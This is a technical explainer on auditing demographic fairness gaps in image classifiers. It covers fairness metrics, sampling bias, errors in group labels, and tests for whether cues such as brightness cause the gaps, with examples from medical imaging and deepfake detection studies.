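| Worst-group accuracy | lowest accuracy in any group | 89.2% | 83.6% | 20% |

Classifier 1 does better on three measures and classifier 2 on four. Differences and ratios disagree because the two classifiers start from different error rates. An increase from 2% to 6% triples the false alarms but adds only 40 per 1,000 healthy people, while an increase from 10% to 16% multiplies them by only 1.6 but adds 60. With more than two groups, auditors usually report the largest gap, the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's.

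Equalized odds requires FPR and FNR to each be equal across groups. Some researchers add the FPR and FNR differences between groups instead of taking the larger one, which gives both classifiers a score of 14 points. Classifier 1 has better worst-group accuracy even though it misses 30% of the ill people in group B, because most people in that group are healthy.

Ratios also depend on whether the auditor counts successes or failures. *An Examination of Fairness of AI Models for Deepfake Detection* (2021) divided each group's FPR and true positive rate (TPR, another name for sensitivity) by those of a reference group, and treated ratios between 0.8 and 1.2 as fair. Classifier 1 detects 80% of the ill people in group A and 70% in group B. With group A as the reference, the ratio is 0.875, which passes. But the classifier misses 20% and 30% of them, a ratio of 1.5, which would fail the test.

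Demographic parity requires the classifier to call the same share of each group positive, whatever the groups' true rates. A perfect classifier would have a gap of 20 points here, because 40% of group A is ill and 20% of group B. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, note that clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis when a disease is more common in one sex. *FYC* (2026), a method for making deepfake detectors fairer, had the best equalized-odds results in every comparison with 12 earlier detectors. It did less well on demographic parity, which its designers deliberately did not target.

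The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias. From 2 December 2027, this requirement will apply to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. However, Grazioso and colleagues point out that the Act does not specify how to measure bias.

### Measures that depend on how common the disease is

Precision, which medical papers call positive predictive value, is the share of positive results that are correct. If α is the share of a group that is ill, then

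precision = α × TPR ÷ (α × TPR + (1 − α) × FPR).

Precision depends on how common a disease is, so two groups with identical error rates will have different precision if the disease is more common in one of them. Nashnoush, D'Couto and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect obstructed airways from chest X-rays at a hospital network in Ontario (*Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity*). Its precision was 77% for men and 64% for women. In the test set, 56.7% of the men's examinations and 42.6% of the women's showed obstruction. If the classifier's overall sensitivity (70%) and specificity (72%) had applied equally to both sexes, its precision would have been 77% for men and 65% for women, so the difference in prevalence could explain nearly the whole gap.

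A difference in how often an object appears in each group's pictures can reverse the measured gap. Hall, Chern and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Towards Reliable Assessments of Demographic Disparities in Multi-Label Image Classifiers*. They compared how well the picture-and-text model CLIP recognised objects in pictures of men and pictures of women, using average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. On the original pictures, CLIP had no significant overall gap. When they sampled the pictures so that both groups had five without the object for every one with it, CLIP did better on the pictures of men. For earrings and helmets, the advantage switched from one group to the other.

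Hall and colleagues recommend either comparing groups' true positive rates (TPR) and false positive rates (FPR) or giving every group the same proportion of positives. Accuracy, like precision, depends on the proportion of positives, α, since it equals α × TPR + (1 − α) × (1 − FPR).

### Equal AUROCs and a single threshold

The AUROC gap is the difference between the groups' AUROCs, and it can be zero even when the error gap is large. This can happen when scores shift, as in the example of the darker pictures, where group B's FNR nearly doubled while its AUROC stayed at 0.921.

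It can also happen when one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose healthy people's scores follow the same bell curve in both groups, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Ill people's scores average 2 in group A, with a standard deviation of 1, and 3.16 in group B, with a standard deviation of 2, perhaps because B's scanner makes some cases obvious and others faint. Both groups have an AUROC of 0.921. The table shows each group's FNR when their FPRs are equal.

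| FPR in both groups | FNR, group A | FNR, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 62.8% | 33.8% |
| 5% | 36.1% | 22.4% |
| 30% | 7.0% | 9.4% |

At a strict threshold, the classifier misses far more people in A, and at a lenient threshold it misses slightly more in B. An auditor therefore has to measure the gap at the threshold the hospital will use.

Most systems apply one threshold to everyone, and this can produce a gap that looks like a failure to detect the disease. Nashnoush and colleagues used a network to estimate a measure of lung function and counted anyone with an estimate below 0.70 as having obstructed airways. Sensitivity was 43% for patients whose surnames suggested Asian ethnicity and 75% for those whose surnames suggested White ethnicity. Specificity was higher for the Asian group, at 81% compared with 67%, so the network was less likely to report obstruction in that group, whether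 or not patients had it.

If we assume that scores follow bell curves of equal width, moving the cut-off for the Asian group until its specificity was also 67% would raise its sensitivity from 43% to about 60%. By this estimate, the threshold explains roughly half of the 32-point gap. The rest would remain because the network separates ill from healthy people less well in the Asian group. The estimate is rough because the 95% interval for the 43% sensitivity runs from 29% to 56%.

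### The competition that rewarded calling every face fake

A program that always outputs "yes" has no gap in FPR or FNR between groups, and something close to this happened in a NeurIPS 2025 competition. The organisers asked teams to build detectors of AI-generated faces that would work equally well for six groups (two sexes by three bands of skin tone). *The Competition of Fairness in AI-generated Face Detection* (Hu, 2026) reports that more than 64 teams registered and 11 beat the baseline.

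In the organisers' proposal, *The Competition of Fairness in AI Face Detection*, Hu, Wang and colleagues planned to rank each detector on demographic parity, two versions of equalized odds, and equality of accuracy, and then average the four ranks. According to TranSpread's *Fairness or folly* (2026), a press release about the results, the top two teams got near-perfect fairness scores by classifying every image as fake, which gave them a false positive rate of 100% and an accuracy of 50%.

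This strategy gives every group an FPR of 100% and an FNR of 0%, so the first three measures are perfect. Accuracy is also equal across groups if each group has the same share of fakes.

As a safeguard, the proposal said the organisers would consider only detectors that beat the baselines on a measure of quality such as AUROC. But AUROC does not depend on the threshold, which the competition fixed at 0.5. A detector that gives every fake a score of 0.9 and every real photograph 0.6 has a perfect AUROC of 1 but calls everything fake. This may be how the two teams qualified.

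The result also complicates the competition's main lesson. Hu reports that the top-ranked entry strongly improved fairness by carefully selecting training data, combining several networks, and taking the highest score across altered copies of each test image. If that entry was one of the two that called everything fake, its fairness scores are not evidence that these techniques help. Hu does warn that fixed thresholds allow trivial solutions, and the organisers now recommend that teams report several trade-offs between accuracy and fairness. Another safeguard would be to set each detector's threshold to give the same overall FPR, say 5%, before comparing groups.

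### Sampling error

Even a well-chosen measure gives only an estimate of the gap. Suppose the true FPR is 10% in every group and the auditor tests 200 healthy people from each. The standard error of one group's FPR is √(0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 200), or 2.1 points. The standard error of the difference between two groups' FPRs is 3.0 points, so 95% of the measured differences will fall within about 5.9 points of zero. With six such groups, the highest and lowest measured FPRs will be 5.4 points apart on average, even though the true rates are equal. In about one audit in 20, they will be more than 8.5 points apart.

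Detecting a real but modest gap takes many more images. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 13%, with the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.13 × 0.87) ÷ 0.03² ≈ 1,770

healthy people per group. The same gap in FNR would require 1,770 ill people per group. If 10% of people have the disease, that means testing 17,700 people from each group.

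Several images of the same patient add less information than the same number of images of different patients. Nashnoush and colleagues tested their network on 3,273 examinations from 708 patients and computed confidence intervals by resampling patients, keeping each patient's examinations together. The interval for overall sensitivity was 65% to 74%, based on 1,618 examinations with obstruction. About 400 independent examinations would have given an interval that wide. Treating all 1,618 as independent would have made the interval half as wide.

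The study's smallest named subgroup was too small to support a conclusion. Patients whose surnames suggested Black ethnicity had 107 examinations, 51 of which showed obstruction. Sensitivity was 82% for this group and 75% for White patients, but the interval around the 82% ran from 52% to 100%. The researchers found no significant difference on any measure, but this does not show that the network works equally well for both groups.

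To test for equality, they checked whether the whole interval for a difference lay within 5 points of zero. None of their 54 comparisons between groups passed. Thirteen showed a significant difference, so for the other 41 they could establish neither a difference nor equality.

### Why measured gaps are too large on average

Sampling error does more than make a gap uncertain. It also makes the gap look larger on average, because chance spreads the groups' measured rates apart even when the true rates are equal. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, proved this for several common measures and confirmed it by simulation for the rest. For the variance of the rates across K groups, the bias has an exact formula:

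expected measured variance = true variance + average of the groups' squared standard errors.

With the six identical groups above, the true variance is zero, but the expected measured variance is 0.00045. Its square root is 2.1 percentage points, which an auditor could mistake for a real spread in FPR.

The bias also distorts comparisons between attributes. When Lum and colleagues divided 5,000 simulated people into more and more groups, the measured disparity rose even when the true rates were identical. A classifier could therefore seem less fair by language than by age just because the auditor used 40 languages and 15 age bands.

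An auditor can correct the upward bias in the measured variance by subtracting the average squared standard error. Negative results are set to zero, which brings back a little upward bias when the true variance is near zero. Bootstrapped confidence intervals need a further correction. Bootstrapping draws many new samples from the test data and remeasures the variance in each, which adds a second layer of chance variation to the one already in the data, so the auditor has to subtract roughly twice as much.

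Lum and colleagues tested this on 100 simulated groups of 50 people with identical true performance. In 1,000 simulations, the 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the true variance of zero with no correction or with the single correction, but they contained it 99.7% of the time with the double correction. When the groups' true performance differed, the intervals contained the true variance 15.4% of the time with no correction, 67.6% with the single correction and 94.9% with the double correction.

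The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000, then compared its TPR across races and age bands. The uncorrected intervals for the variance excluded zero, which suggested a clear disparity, but the corrected intervals included zero. Some groups were tiny, such as the oldest age band, which had roughly 15 people, or 0.1% of the test set.

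The correction applies to the variance, but most audits report the largest gap. An auditor can instead simulate groups of the same sizes with identical error rates and check how often chance alone produces a largest gap at least as big as the measured one.

### Who belongs to which group

An audit also needs a group label for each image. Labels can come from self-reports, observers, a scale of skin tones, or software. Nashnoush and colleagues had no self-reported ethnicity for their Canadian patients, so they matched surnames to American census data and assigned each patient the most probable category. In the deepfake competition, software inferred sex and skin tone from the pictures. Hall and colleagues initially relied on annotators' labels, and found that many pictures labelled "mother" and "child" showed animals.

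Many researchers have used the Fitzpatrick skin type. Dermatologists introduced it in 1975 to choose doses of ultraviolet light for patients with white skin, and two types for darker skin were added in 1988. It is based on questions about how the skin reacts to the sun, but computer scientists later had raters assign it from photographs. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) compared indirect measures of skin tone from photographs and self-reported Fitzpatrick type with direct measurements on 345 people. They photographed each person with nine devices, calculated the lightness of the face from the pixels, and measured the skin on each cheek with a calibrated sensor.

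Lightness calculated from different photographs of the same person varied widely and became more consistent only when the researchers controlled the camera, background and surroundings more tightly. Fitzpatrick type was no better a measure of tone. The types people reported for themselves corresponded more closely to race than to the sensor's readings.

Howard and colleagues also simulated a face recogniser whose errors depended only on skin lightness. An analysis that used noisy estimates of lightness could wrongly identify race as the cause. For example, suppose the average lightness of two racial groups differs by 20 units, and the noise in the estimates is as large as the natural variation within each group. The best guess for a person's true lightness is then halfway between their estimate and their group's average. Two people with the same estimate, one from each group, will therefore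 differ in true lightness by 10 units on average, so race will still predict errors after the auditor adjusts for estimated lightness.

Random mistakes in group labels shrink the measured gap. Suppose the true FPRs of two equally large groups are 5% and 15%, and 20% of the labels are swapped. The measured FPRs are 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 15% = 7% and 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 5% = 13%, so the measured gap is 6 points instead of 10. The gap shrinks more when one group is a minority. If the group with the higher FPR makes up only 10% of the people, most of those labelled as members will belong to the majority. The measured FPRs are then 8.1% and 5.3%, a gap of less than 3 points.

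Errors in skin-tone labels can create an apparent gap between groups if they depend on lighting. Suppose a classifier's false positive rate (FPR) is 5% on bright photographs and 20% on dim ones, regardless of skin tone. The test set has 1,000 negative photographs of light-skinned people and 1,000 of dark-skinned people, and half of each are dim, so the true FPR is 12.5% for both groups. Software that estimates skin tone from the pixels labels 200 of the dim photographs of light-skinned people as dark-skinned, and 200 of the bright photographs of dark-skinned people as light-skinned. The measured FPR is then 9.5% for the group labeled light-skinned and 15.5% for the group labeled dark-skinned.

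The photographs labelled dark-skinned now include 700 dim ones and 300 bright ones, and have an FPR of 15.5%. Those labelled light-skinned have the opposite mix and an FPR of 9.5%. The audit therefore shows a 6-point gap between skin tones that does not exist, even though only 20% of the labels are wrong, the same share as in the first example. Brightness, a non-semantic cue, has distorted the group labels as well as the classifier's output.

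If the group labels are uncertain, an auditor can weight each person by their probability of belonging to each group instead of assigning them to the most likely one. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) does this with race and ethnicity probabilities estimated from names and other information, and it bounds how far the resulting gap can be from the true one.

### Splitting three skin-tone groups into six

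The measured gap also depends on the number of groups. Paxton, Aslansefat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Skin Color Bias in Skin Lesion Classification*, trained four networks on each of two sets of skin photographs to separate benign from malignant lesions. They calculated skin tone from the pixels around the lesion and measured the gaps with three tone groups and with six. Averaged over the eight combinations of network and photo set, the FPR gap was 13.6 points with three groups and 21.8 with six, and the TPR gap was 20.9 and 28.6. Every gap they measured was larger with six groups.

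Paxton and colleagues argue that broad categories average out real differences between similar tones. That is plausible, but the consistent increase in the gap is weak evidence for it. If the six groups subdivide the three, each broad group's FPR is an average of the FPRs inside it. The highest FPR among the six must then be at least as high as the highest among the three, and the lowest at least as low, so using the finer groups can't shrink the gap.

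Chance would also widen the gap. If 1,200 healthy people all have a true FPR of 10%, the expected gap is 2.5 points with three equal groups and 5.4 points with six. Paxton and colleagues attribute the largest increases, of 33 to 42 points on a score that combines precision and sensitivity, partly to groups with few images. Darker skin was also scarce in the data, and the makers of one of the two image sets had adjusted the colour and brightness of the pictures, which may have affected the tone estimates.

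One proposal is to treat skin tone as continuous and fit a smooth curve of the classifier's accuracy against it. This removes the arbitrary boundaries between skin-tone groups and shows where the data are too sparse for a firm estimate. But tone is still calculated from pixels, so lighting can distort the curve too.

### Wrong answers in the test set

An audit counts errors against reference labels, which can be wrong. Suppose group B has 1,000 people, of whom 100 are ill. The classifier detects 80 of them and raises 90 false alarms among the 900 healthy people, so its true FNR is 20% and its true FPR is 10%. The reference labels come from reports in which doctors overlooked 30 of the ill people.

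If the doctors overlooked them at random, the classifier will have detected about 24 of the 30, and the audit will count these correct detections as false alarms. The measured FPR rises to 12.3% while the FNR stays at 20%. But doctors are more likely to overlook faint cases, which the classifier may miss too. If the 30 include all 20 people the classifier missed, the measured FNR falls to 0% and the FPR is 10.8%. The audit would then show no missed patients in the group where both the doctors and the classifier missed the most.

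Labels can also mean different things for different groups. Hall and colleagues examined the objects with the largest gaps in their audits and found that annotators had often labelled hair ties as neckties in pictures of women, but seldom in pictures of men. In a collection of household photographs from around the world, about 30% of the photographs labelled "shower" from Asia showed buckets or basins, compared with fewer than 5% of those from Europe. Many of the photographs labelled "toilet paper" from Asia showed a source of water and no paper.

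A classifier that fails on these pictures may recognise neckties and showers equally well in every group. The bucket is harder to judge, because someone who washes with one may reasonably call it a shower. The gap then reflects how narrowly the developers defined "shower", and whether it counts as an error depends on what the classifier is for.

The measured gap also depends on how an auditor matches the dataset's labels to the classifier's categories. Hall and colleagues matched the labels of the household photographs to a list of 1,000 categories and to a much longer one, and the same network's gap for Africa was larger with the shorter list.

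A test set from the same hospitals as the training data can also hide a classifier's reliance on scanner traces. A trace that predicted the label in training will usually still predict it in the test set, so relying on it may cause few errors.

### Many classes at once

The measures so far assume a yes-or-no answer, but many classifiers choose among several categories. Auditors often use a one-versus-rest approach, treating each category in turn as "yes" and all the others as "no". This can hide a serious gap between groups. Suppose a classifier sorts skin lesions into melanoma, other cancers and harmless moles, and misses 20% of melanomas in both group A and group B. It labels all the missed melanomas in group A as another cancer, so those patients still see a specialist, but it labels those in group B as harmless. An audit of melanoma against the rest finds no gap, because the FNR is 20%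 in both groups.

An audit comparing harmless moles with the rest would show only a small gap. If melanomas are 10% of the cancers in the test set and the classifier otherwise performs equally, the gap in false-negative rates is 2 points.

Grazioso and colleagues solve this by comparing every combination of true and predicted category separately and reporting the largest difference between any two groups. In the example, the gap for melanomas called harmless is 20 points. They tested this on two sets of personal records, not images. One classifier predicted whether students would drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, and the groups combined gender with whether the student came from abroad. The equalized-odds gap was 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they reduced the same predictions to yes-or-no answers, the gap was between 0.40 and 0.45, depending on which outcome they treated as "yes".

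In the experiments, one-versus-rest comparisons usually understated the gap, by up to 0.4, but sometimes overstated it. Part of the understatement comes from comparing one category's gap with the largest gap over all categories, so an auditor would reduce it by checking every category and reporting the largest gap.

The larger figure is not necessarily closer to the truth either. With three outcomes and four groups, the multi-class measure is the largest of 54 differences. Grazioso and colleagues also calculated it on a tenth of the data at a time and averaged the results, so each calculation used even fewer examples from the small groups. Lum and colleagues' work suggests that such a measure will be too high even if the groups have identical error rates, and Grazioso and colleagues did not correct for this.

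## How can an auditor tell whether a non-semantic cue causes the gap?

An auditor may find that a classifier makes more errors on one group and that this group's images are darker. Darkness might cause the gap or only accompany the real cause. To find out, the auditor has to distinguish encoding a cue from using it. A network encodes a cue if someone could work out the cue from the network's internal features, the numbers it computes from an image before it gives a score. It uses the cue if its score depends on the cue. A cue can cause errors only if the network uses it, but encoding is much easier to test.

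### Reading a cue from a frozen network

Auditors usually use a probe to test whether a classifier encodes a cue. They replace the trained classifier's final layer, which turns features into a score, and keep the other layers fixed. They then train the new layer to predict the cue or the patient's group. If it predicts well on new images, the features contain that information.

Even if a probe can detect a cue, the classifier may not use it, because the probe's new layer can combine the same features differently from the classifier's original layer. Suppose a network's disease score is the sum of two features, and one scanner raises the first feature by 1 and lowers the second by 1. The difference between the features changes by 2, so a probe that subtracts one from the other can identify the scanner, but the sum, and therefore the diagnosis, stays the same.

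Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) ran the same probe for race on four networks in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. The table shows the probe's AUROC for identifying each racial group in CheXpert, a public set of chest X-rays.

| What the frozen network had learned from | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays of all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
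| X-rays of White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Nothing (random settings) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on everyday photographs was not trained on any X-rays, yet probes predicted race from its features as accurately as from those of the disease classifiers. Even random features kept some information about race. An auditor who reports a probe result without these baselines can easily mistake a property of the images for something the classifier learned.

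A failed probe is more informative. The final layer of most classifiers is a weighted sum of the features, so if a cue consistently raised or lowered the scores, a probe could use the same weights to detect the cue. If a probe fails to detect the cue given enough images, the cue is unlikely to have a consistent effect on the scores.

Researchers still disagree about how much it matters that a classifier's features encode demographic information. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* applied probes to classifiers of X-rays, skin images and eye images. It found that the features contained significant information about age, race and sex, and concluded that this encoding leads to fairness gaps.

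### Removing an attribute from the features

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, measured encoding and use in the same networks. They used 230,697 chest X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR, a public dataset from one American hospital, and six networks that had not been trained on these images. On each network's frozen features, they trained a simple classifier for each of ten findings, such as effusion. Then they removed one patient attribute at a time. To remove sex, for example, they estimated the average difference in each feature between men and women, subtracted it, retrained the classifier and recorded how far its AUROC fell. They did this for 24 attributes, including 20 illnesses from hospital records.

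| Attribute | AUROC of the probe | Average fall in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | less than 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The probes detected sex better than any other attribute, but the classifiers performed almost as well without it. How strongly an attribute was associated with a finding among the patients explained about half of the variation in these drops in performance. Adding how well the probes detected the attribute explained less than one percentage point more.

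Removing race also barely changed the average gap between the highest and lowest AUROCs among four racial groups, which was 0.071 before and 0.070 after. Kim and colleagues infer that such gaps come mainly from differences in how findings appear and how common they are in each group. Part of the gap is probably chance, because it is the largest difference among four groups, some of them small. When each group's AUROC was first averaged over findings, the groups differed by only 0.015.

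The evidence that the networks don't use these cues is weaker than these numbers suggest. The method removes only information that a weighted sum of the features can recover, and a more flexible network could still recover sex from the remaining features with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. The test also relies on AUROC within each group, which doesn't change when all of a group's scores shift by the same amount. Subtracting the average difference between two groups causes just such a shift, unless retraining changes the weights. A race effect that shifted one group's scores could therefore produce a large FNR gap and barely show up in this test. At a fixed threshold, the networks did have specificity gaps of 14 to 17 points between age groups and between racial groups.

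### Comparing images that share the cue

The simplest check on whether a cue explains a gap is to compare the two groups' error rates on images with similar values of the cue, or to reweight the test set so that the cue is equally common in both groups. Neither method requires access to the network's features.

Glocker and colleagues tested whether differences in age and disease could explain a classifier's racial gaps on chest X-rays. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the others, and disease rates differed between groups. With a single threshold, the classifier wrongly labeled 23% of Black patients with a finding as "no finding," compared with 20% of White patients with a finding. After the researchers resampled the test set to balance race, age and disease, both figures were 20%. In MIMIC-CXR, the same gap shrank from 6 percentage points to 1. Resampling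 did not close the gap for effusion in CheXpert, where the classifier missed 29% of effusions in Black patients and 23% in White patients before resampling, and 28% and 22% after.

If a gap shrinks after matching, the matched factor, or something correlated with it, explains part of the gap. If the gap doesn't shrink, the factor probably doesn't explain it, unless the auditor measured the factor badly or matched too coarsely.

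Matching is easy to over-interpret because cues are often correlated. An auditor who matches on the AP view also partly matches on how ill the patients are, so if the gap closes, either the view or the illness could be responsible. A gap that matching explains still affects patients. In the original test set, Black patients received a false "no finding" more often, even if a difference in average age explains why.

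### Destroying the content

Unlike matching, a destructive test does not require the auditor to guess which cue to test. The auditor removes most of a picture's meaning and checks how well a classifier can still label it. For example, the auditor can shuffle squares of the picture, keep only its high or low frequencies, or replace it with its average colour.

An auditor can train a new classifier on such pictures to learn about the dataset. If the new classifier beats guessing, some property left in the pictures predicts the label and may be available as a shortcut. Zeng and colleagues showed in this way that average colour alone helps identify which web collection a picture came from. But the classifier under audit may never have learned that shortcut. To test that classifier directly, the auditor can give it the scrambled pictures and compare its answers by group. If it labels 30% of group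 A's scrambled X-rays as ill and 15% of group B's, something other than the overall anatomy, such as exposure or grain, is probably affecting the groups' results differently.

Legitimate signs, such as the colour of a mole, can survive shuffling, so high accuracy on shuffled skin images doesn't prove that the classifier relies on an irrelevant cue. Low accuracy doesn't rule out such reliance either, because the network wasn't trained on shuffled images and may fail on them because they are unfamiliar. People also can't settle the question by looking at the images. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes work in which software predicted patients' race even from images too degraded for experts to recognise as medical images.

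### Changing only the cue

A stronger test is to change only the cue. The auditor darkens each test image, for example by the average brightness difference between the two groups, runs the classifier on both versions and counts how many decisions change in each group. Each image serves as its own control, so differences between patients can't explain the changes.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, scored a network's reliance on a cue by how often adding the cue switched its prediction to the category paired with that cue. In one experiment, they pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children's hands whenever the child had not reached puberty. They then took untagged X-rays that the network had put in another age category, added the tag, and counted how many switched to "pre-puberty".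 They treated a network as reliant on a cue if more than 85% switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% switched for every cue and category.

If editing the cue changes a decision, the classifier responds to the edit, but the cue causes a gap only if it is also more common in one group. As in the earlier example of dark pictures, the gap equals the change in the error rate, measured by the edit test, times the difference in how common the cue is in the two groups. If no decisions change, the classifier does not respond to the cue over the range tested, though it may still respond to other cues that usually accompany it.

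The main danger is that the edit also alters the signal. Darkening an X-ray might hide a faint effusion, and the classifier would then miss it even if it had never learned to associate dark images with health. Images of healthy people help separate these explanations, because a learned shortcut should change their scores too, while hiding signs of disease should mostly affect the scores of ill people. The auditor can also brighten the dark images. If the classifier then finds effusions it had missed, the dark images still contained the information.

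Brightness is easy to edit, but changing a person's apparent sex requires generative software that may alter other things too. Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, used such software to edit the apparent sex of people in two sets of face photographs. They kept an edited pair only if at least three of five human checkers accepted it, which left 230 of 720 pairs from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and 144 of 632 from the other set, LFW.

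### A classifier can pass an edit test and still have a gap

Jung and colleagues used the surviving pairs to compare counterfactual fairness with group fairness. Counterfactual fairness requires a classifier to give the same answer when only the sensitive attribute changes, and group fairness here means equalized odds. The classifier had to recognise blond hair, which is much more common among women than men in CelebA. The table compares ordinary training with two methods that use edited pictures.

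| Training | Answers that change when sex is edited | Equalized-odds gap | Answers that change when hair length is edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 47.1 points | 15.3% |
| Penalty for responding to the sex edit | 2.5% | 51.0 points | 20.4% |
| The same penalty, plus imitation of an ordinary network | 4.4% | 13.2 points | 10.9% |

The penalty made the classifier respond to the edit far less often, but the gap between men and women grew. Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which is strongly correlated with sex in the photographs. The edits changed features such as the beard and jawline but were meant to leave hair length alone, so a classifier that can no longer infer sex from the face may rely more on hair. Jung and colleagues also proved that if a classifier ignores the edited attribute completely, its equalized-odds gap has an upper limit set by a measure of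 how much the correlated attribute can change its predictions.

Jung and colleagues added noise to the small photographs of CIFAR-10 so that it correlated with the label, and altered the contrast so that it correlated with the noise. With a training penalty, editing the noise changed 2.1% of the classifier's answers instead of 17.9%, but the equalized-odds gap between noisy and clean pictures rose from 27.5 to 33.2 points. An auditor who tests only one cue could therefore clear a classifier that has switched to another. To avoid this, the auditor can edit several correlated cues, separately and together, and also measure the group gap.

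### Varying how much the network encodes

The tests so far examine a finished classifier. In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) instead retrained the classifier many times, varying how strongly it encoded an attribute, and checked whether the gap changed as well.

Brown and colleagues added a layer that predicted the patient's age from the same features that another layer used to predict effusion. During training, the age layer's corrections pushed the shared features to represent age more clearly or, with the sign reversed, to hide it. They trained 125 models, using 25 strengths of this push with five random starts each. For each model, they measured encoding as a probe's average error in guessing age, and unfairness as the rate at which the odds of a positive answer changed with age among the ill and among the healthy.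 If the classifier uses age as a shortcut, models that encode age less should be fairer, so the correlation between the probe's error and unfairness should be negative.

| Training data | Correlation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Original (mean ages 51.3 with effusion, 48.2 without) | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Age difference enlarged to 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
| Ages balanced | 0.12 | 0.22 |

The test therefore found a strong shortcut where the researchers had planted one and none where they had removed the link. The same experiment shows that how well a model encodes age is a poor guide to how much its predictions depend on age. Among models whose probes predicted age about equally well, with errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the odds changed by an average of 47% per decade of age after training on the skewed data and 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

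Brown and colleagues also found that unfairness rose as a classifier for enlarged hearts encoded race more strongly (correlation 0.47). In an acne classifier, they found a large age gap but no significant correlation between unfairness and the encoding of age (−0.18, p = 0.07), and concluded that shortcut learning was probably not the main cause. This is weak evidence against shortcut learning, because the correlation is almost as large as the −0.22 they took as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and the two p-values fall on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold.

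A positive result is good evidence that the training process produces a gap through the attribute or something tied to it. But suppressing age may also suppress legitimate signs that vary with age, and in the original effusion data, models that encoded age less performed worse overall. A negative result means little if the attempts to change the encoding barely changed it, or if the groups were too small to measure the gap reliably. The same method could vary the encoding of exposure or scanner type, but it requires the training data and the means to train many times, which an outside auditor seldom has.

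### Why heat maps miss diffuse cues

Developers often look for shortcuts with heat maps, which colour each pixel by its estimated influence on the score. These maps can reveal a metal token in the corner of an X-ray, but they are poorly suited to exposure or compression, which affect the whole image. If a score depends only on average brightness, for example, every pixel has the same influence and the map is a uniform tint. Even a map that highlights the lung shows only where the influence is, not whether it comes from fluid or image grain.

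Adebayo and colleagues tested four heat-map methods on networks they trained to rely on a pasted tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background. The maps usually highlighted the tag when it was present, but all the methods did poorly at detecting the blur. The maps also highlighted the tag in networks that did not use it.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts gave a shortcut-reliant classifier a median rating of 3 when shown heat maps and 4 when shown no explanation, so they did not clearly reject it. Among those who knew what to look for, only users of a different method rejected it, with a median rating of 2. That method measures how strongly a named concept, such as "stripes", affects the output, so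 the user has to suspect the concept first.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that heat maps contain more information than people can see. For each artificial cue, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not, using simple pictures of shapes. They also trained a program to tell from a heat map which kind of network had produced it. On new networks, the program was right 80% of the time when the cue was a small square and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. But the program needed examples of networks that relied on the same cue, so an auditor would have to suspect the cue already.

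Summing heat maps over many images may also help. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) sums them within meaningful regions of the picture, and this revealed shortcuts that appeared in only a small fraction of images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) proposes comparing maps quantitatively when people can't see the cue. Both methods look for regions, so a cue spread evenly across the image should still be hard to detect.

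### Using software to suggest cues

Generated images can show where an influential region is and how its appearance affects a classifier's answers. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator alongside a classifier, so that the generator learned to reproduce the features that affect the classifier's answers. They then adjusted the generator's internal settings one at a time, kept the settings that changed the answers most, and showed the altered images to a panel of clinicians, engineers and social scientists.

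Darker chest X-rays raised the classifier's "abnormal" score. The panel suggested that portable machines vary more in exposure and that technicians use them for sicker patients. In eye photographs, thicker eyeliner raised the score for low haemoglobin, perhaps because women of reproductive age are more likely both to wear eyeliner and to have low haemoglobin.

These explanations are hypotheses, and Lang and colleagues state that their method does not establish causes. In a classifier that predicted race from chest X-rays, a higher collarbone, typical of portable images, lowered the score for being Black. The panel had expected the reverse, because Black patients are more often in hospital. One possible reason is that White patients were relatively more common among the portable images in the training data.

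An auditor can also use software to describe how two sets of images differ. *RadDiff* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which one model proposes differences from a sample of 20 images per set and another checks each proposal against all the images. The best proposals guide another round, in which the system zooms in on relevant regions. On 57 pairs of X-ray sets with known differences, the system's first answer scored 47%, with half credit for partial matches, but only 23% on the 13 hardest pairs.

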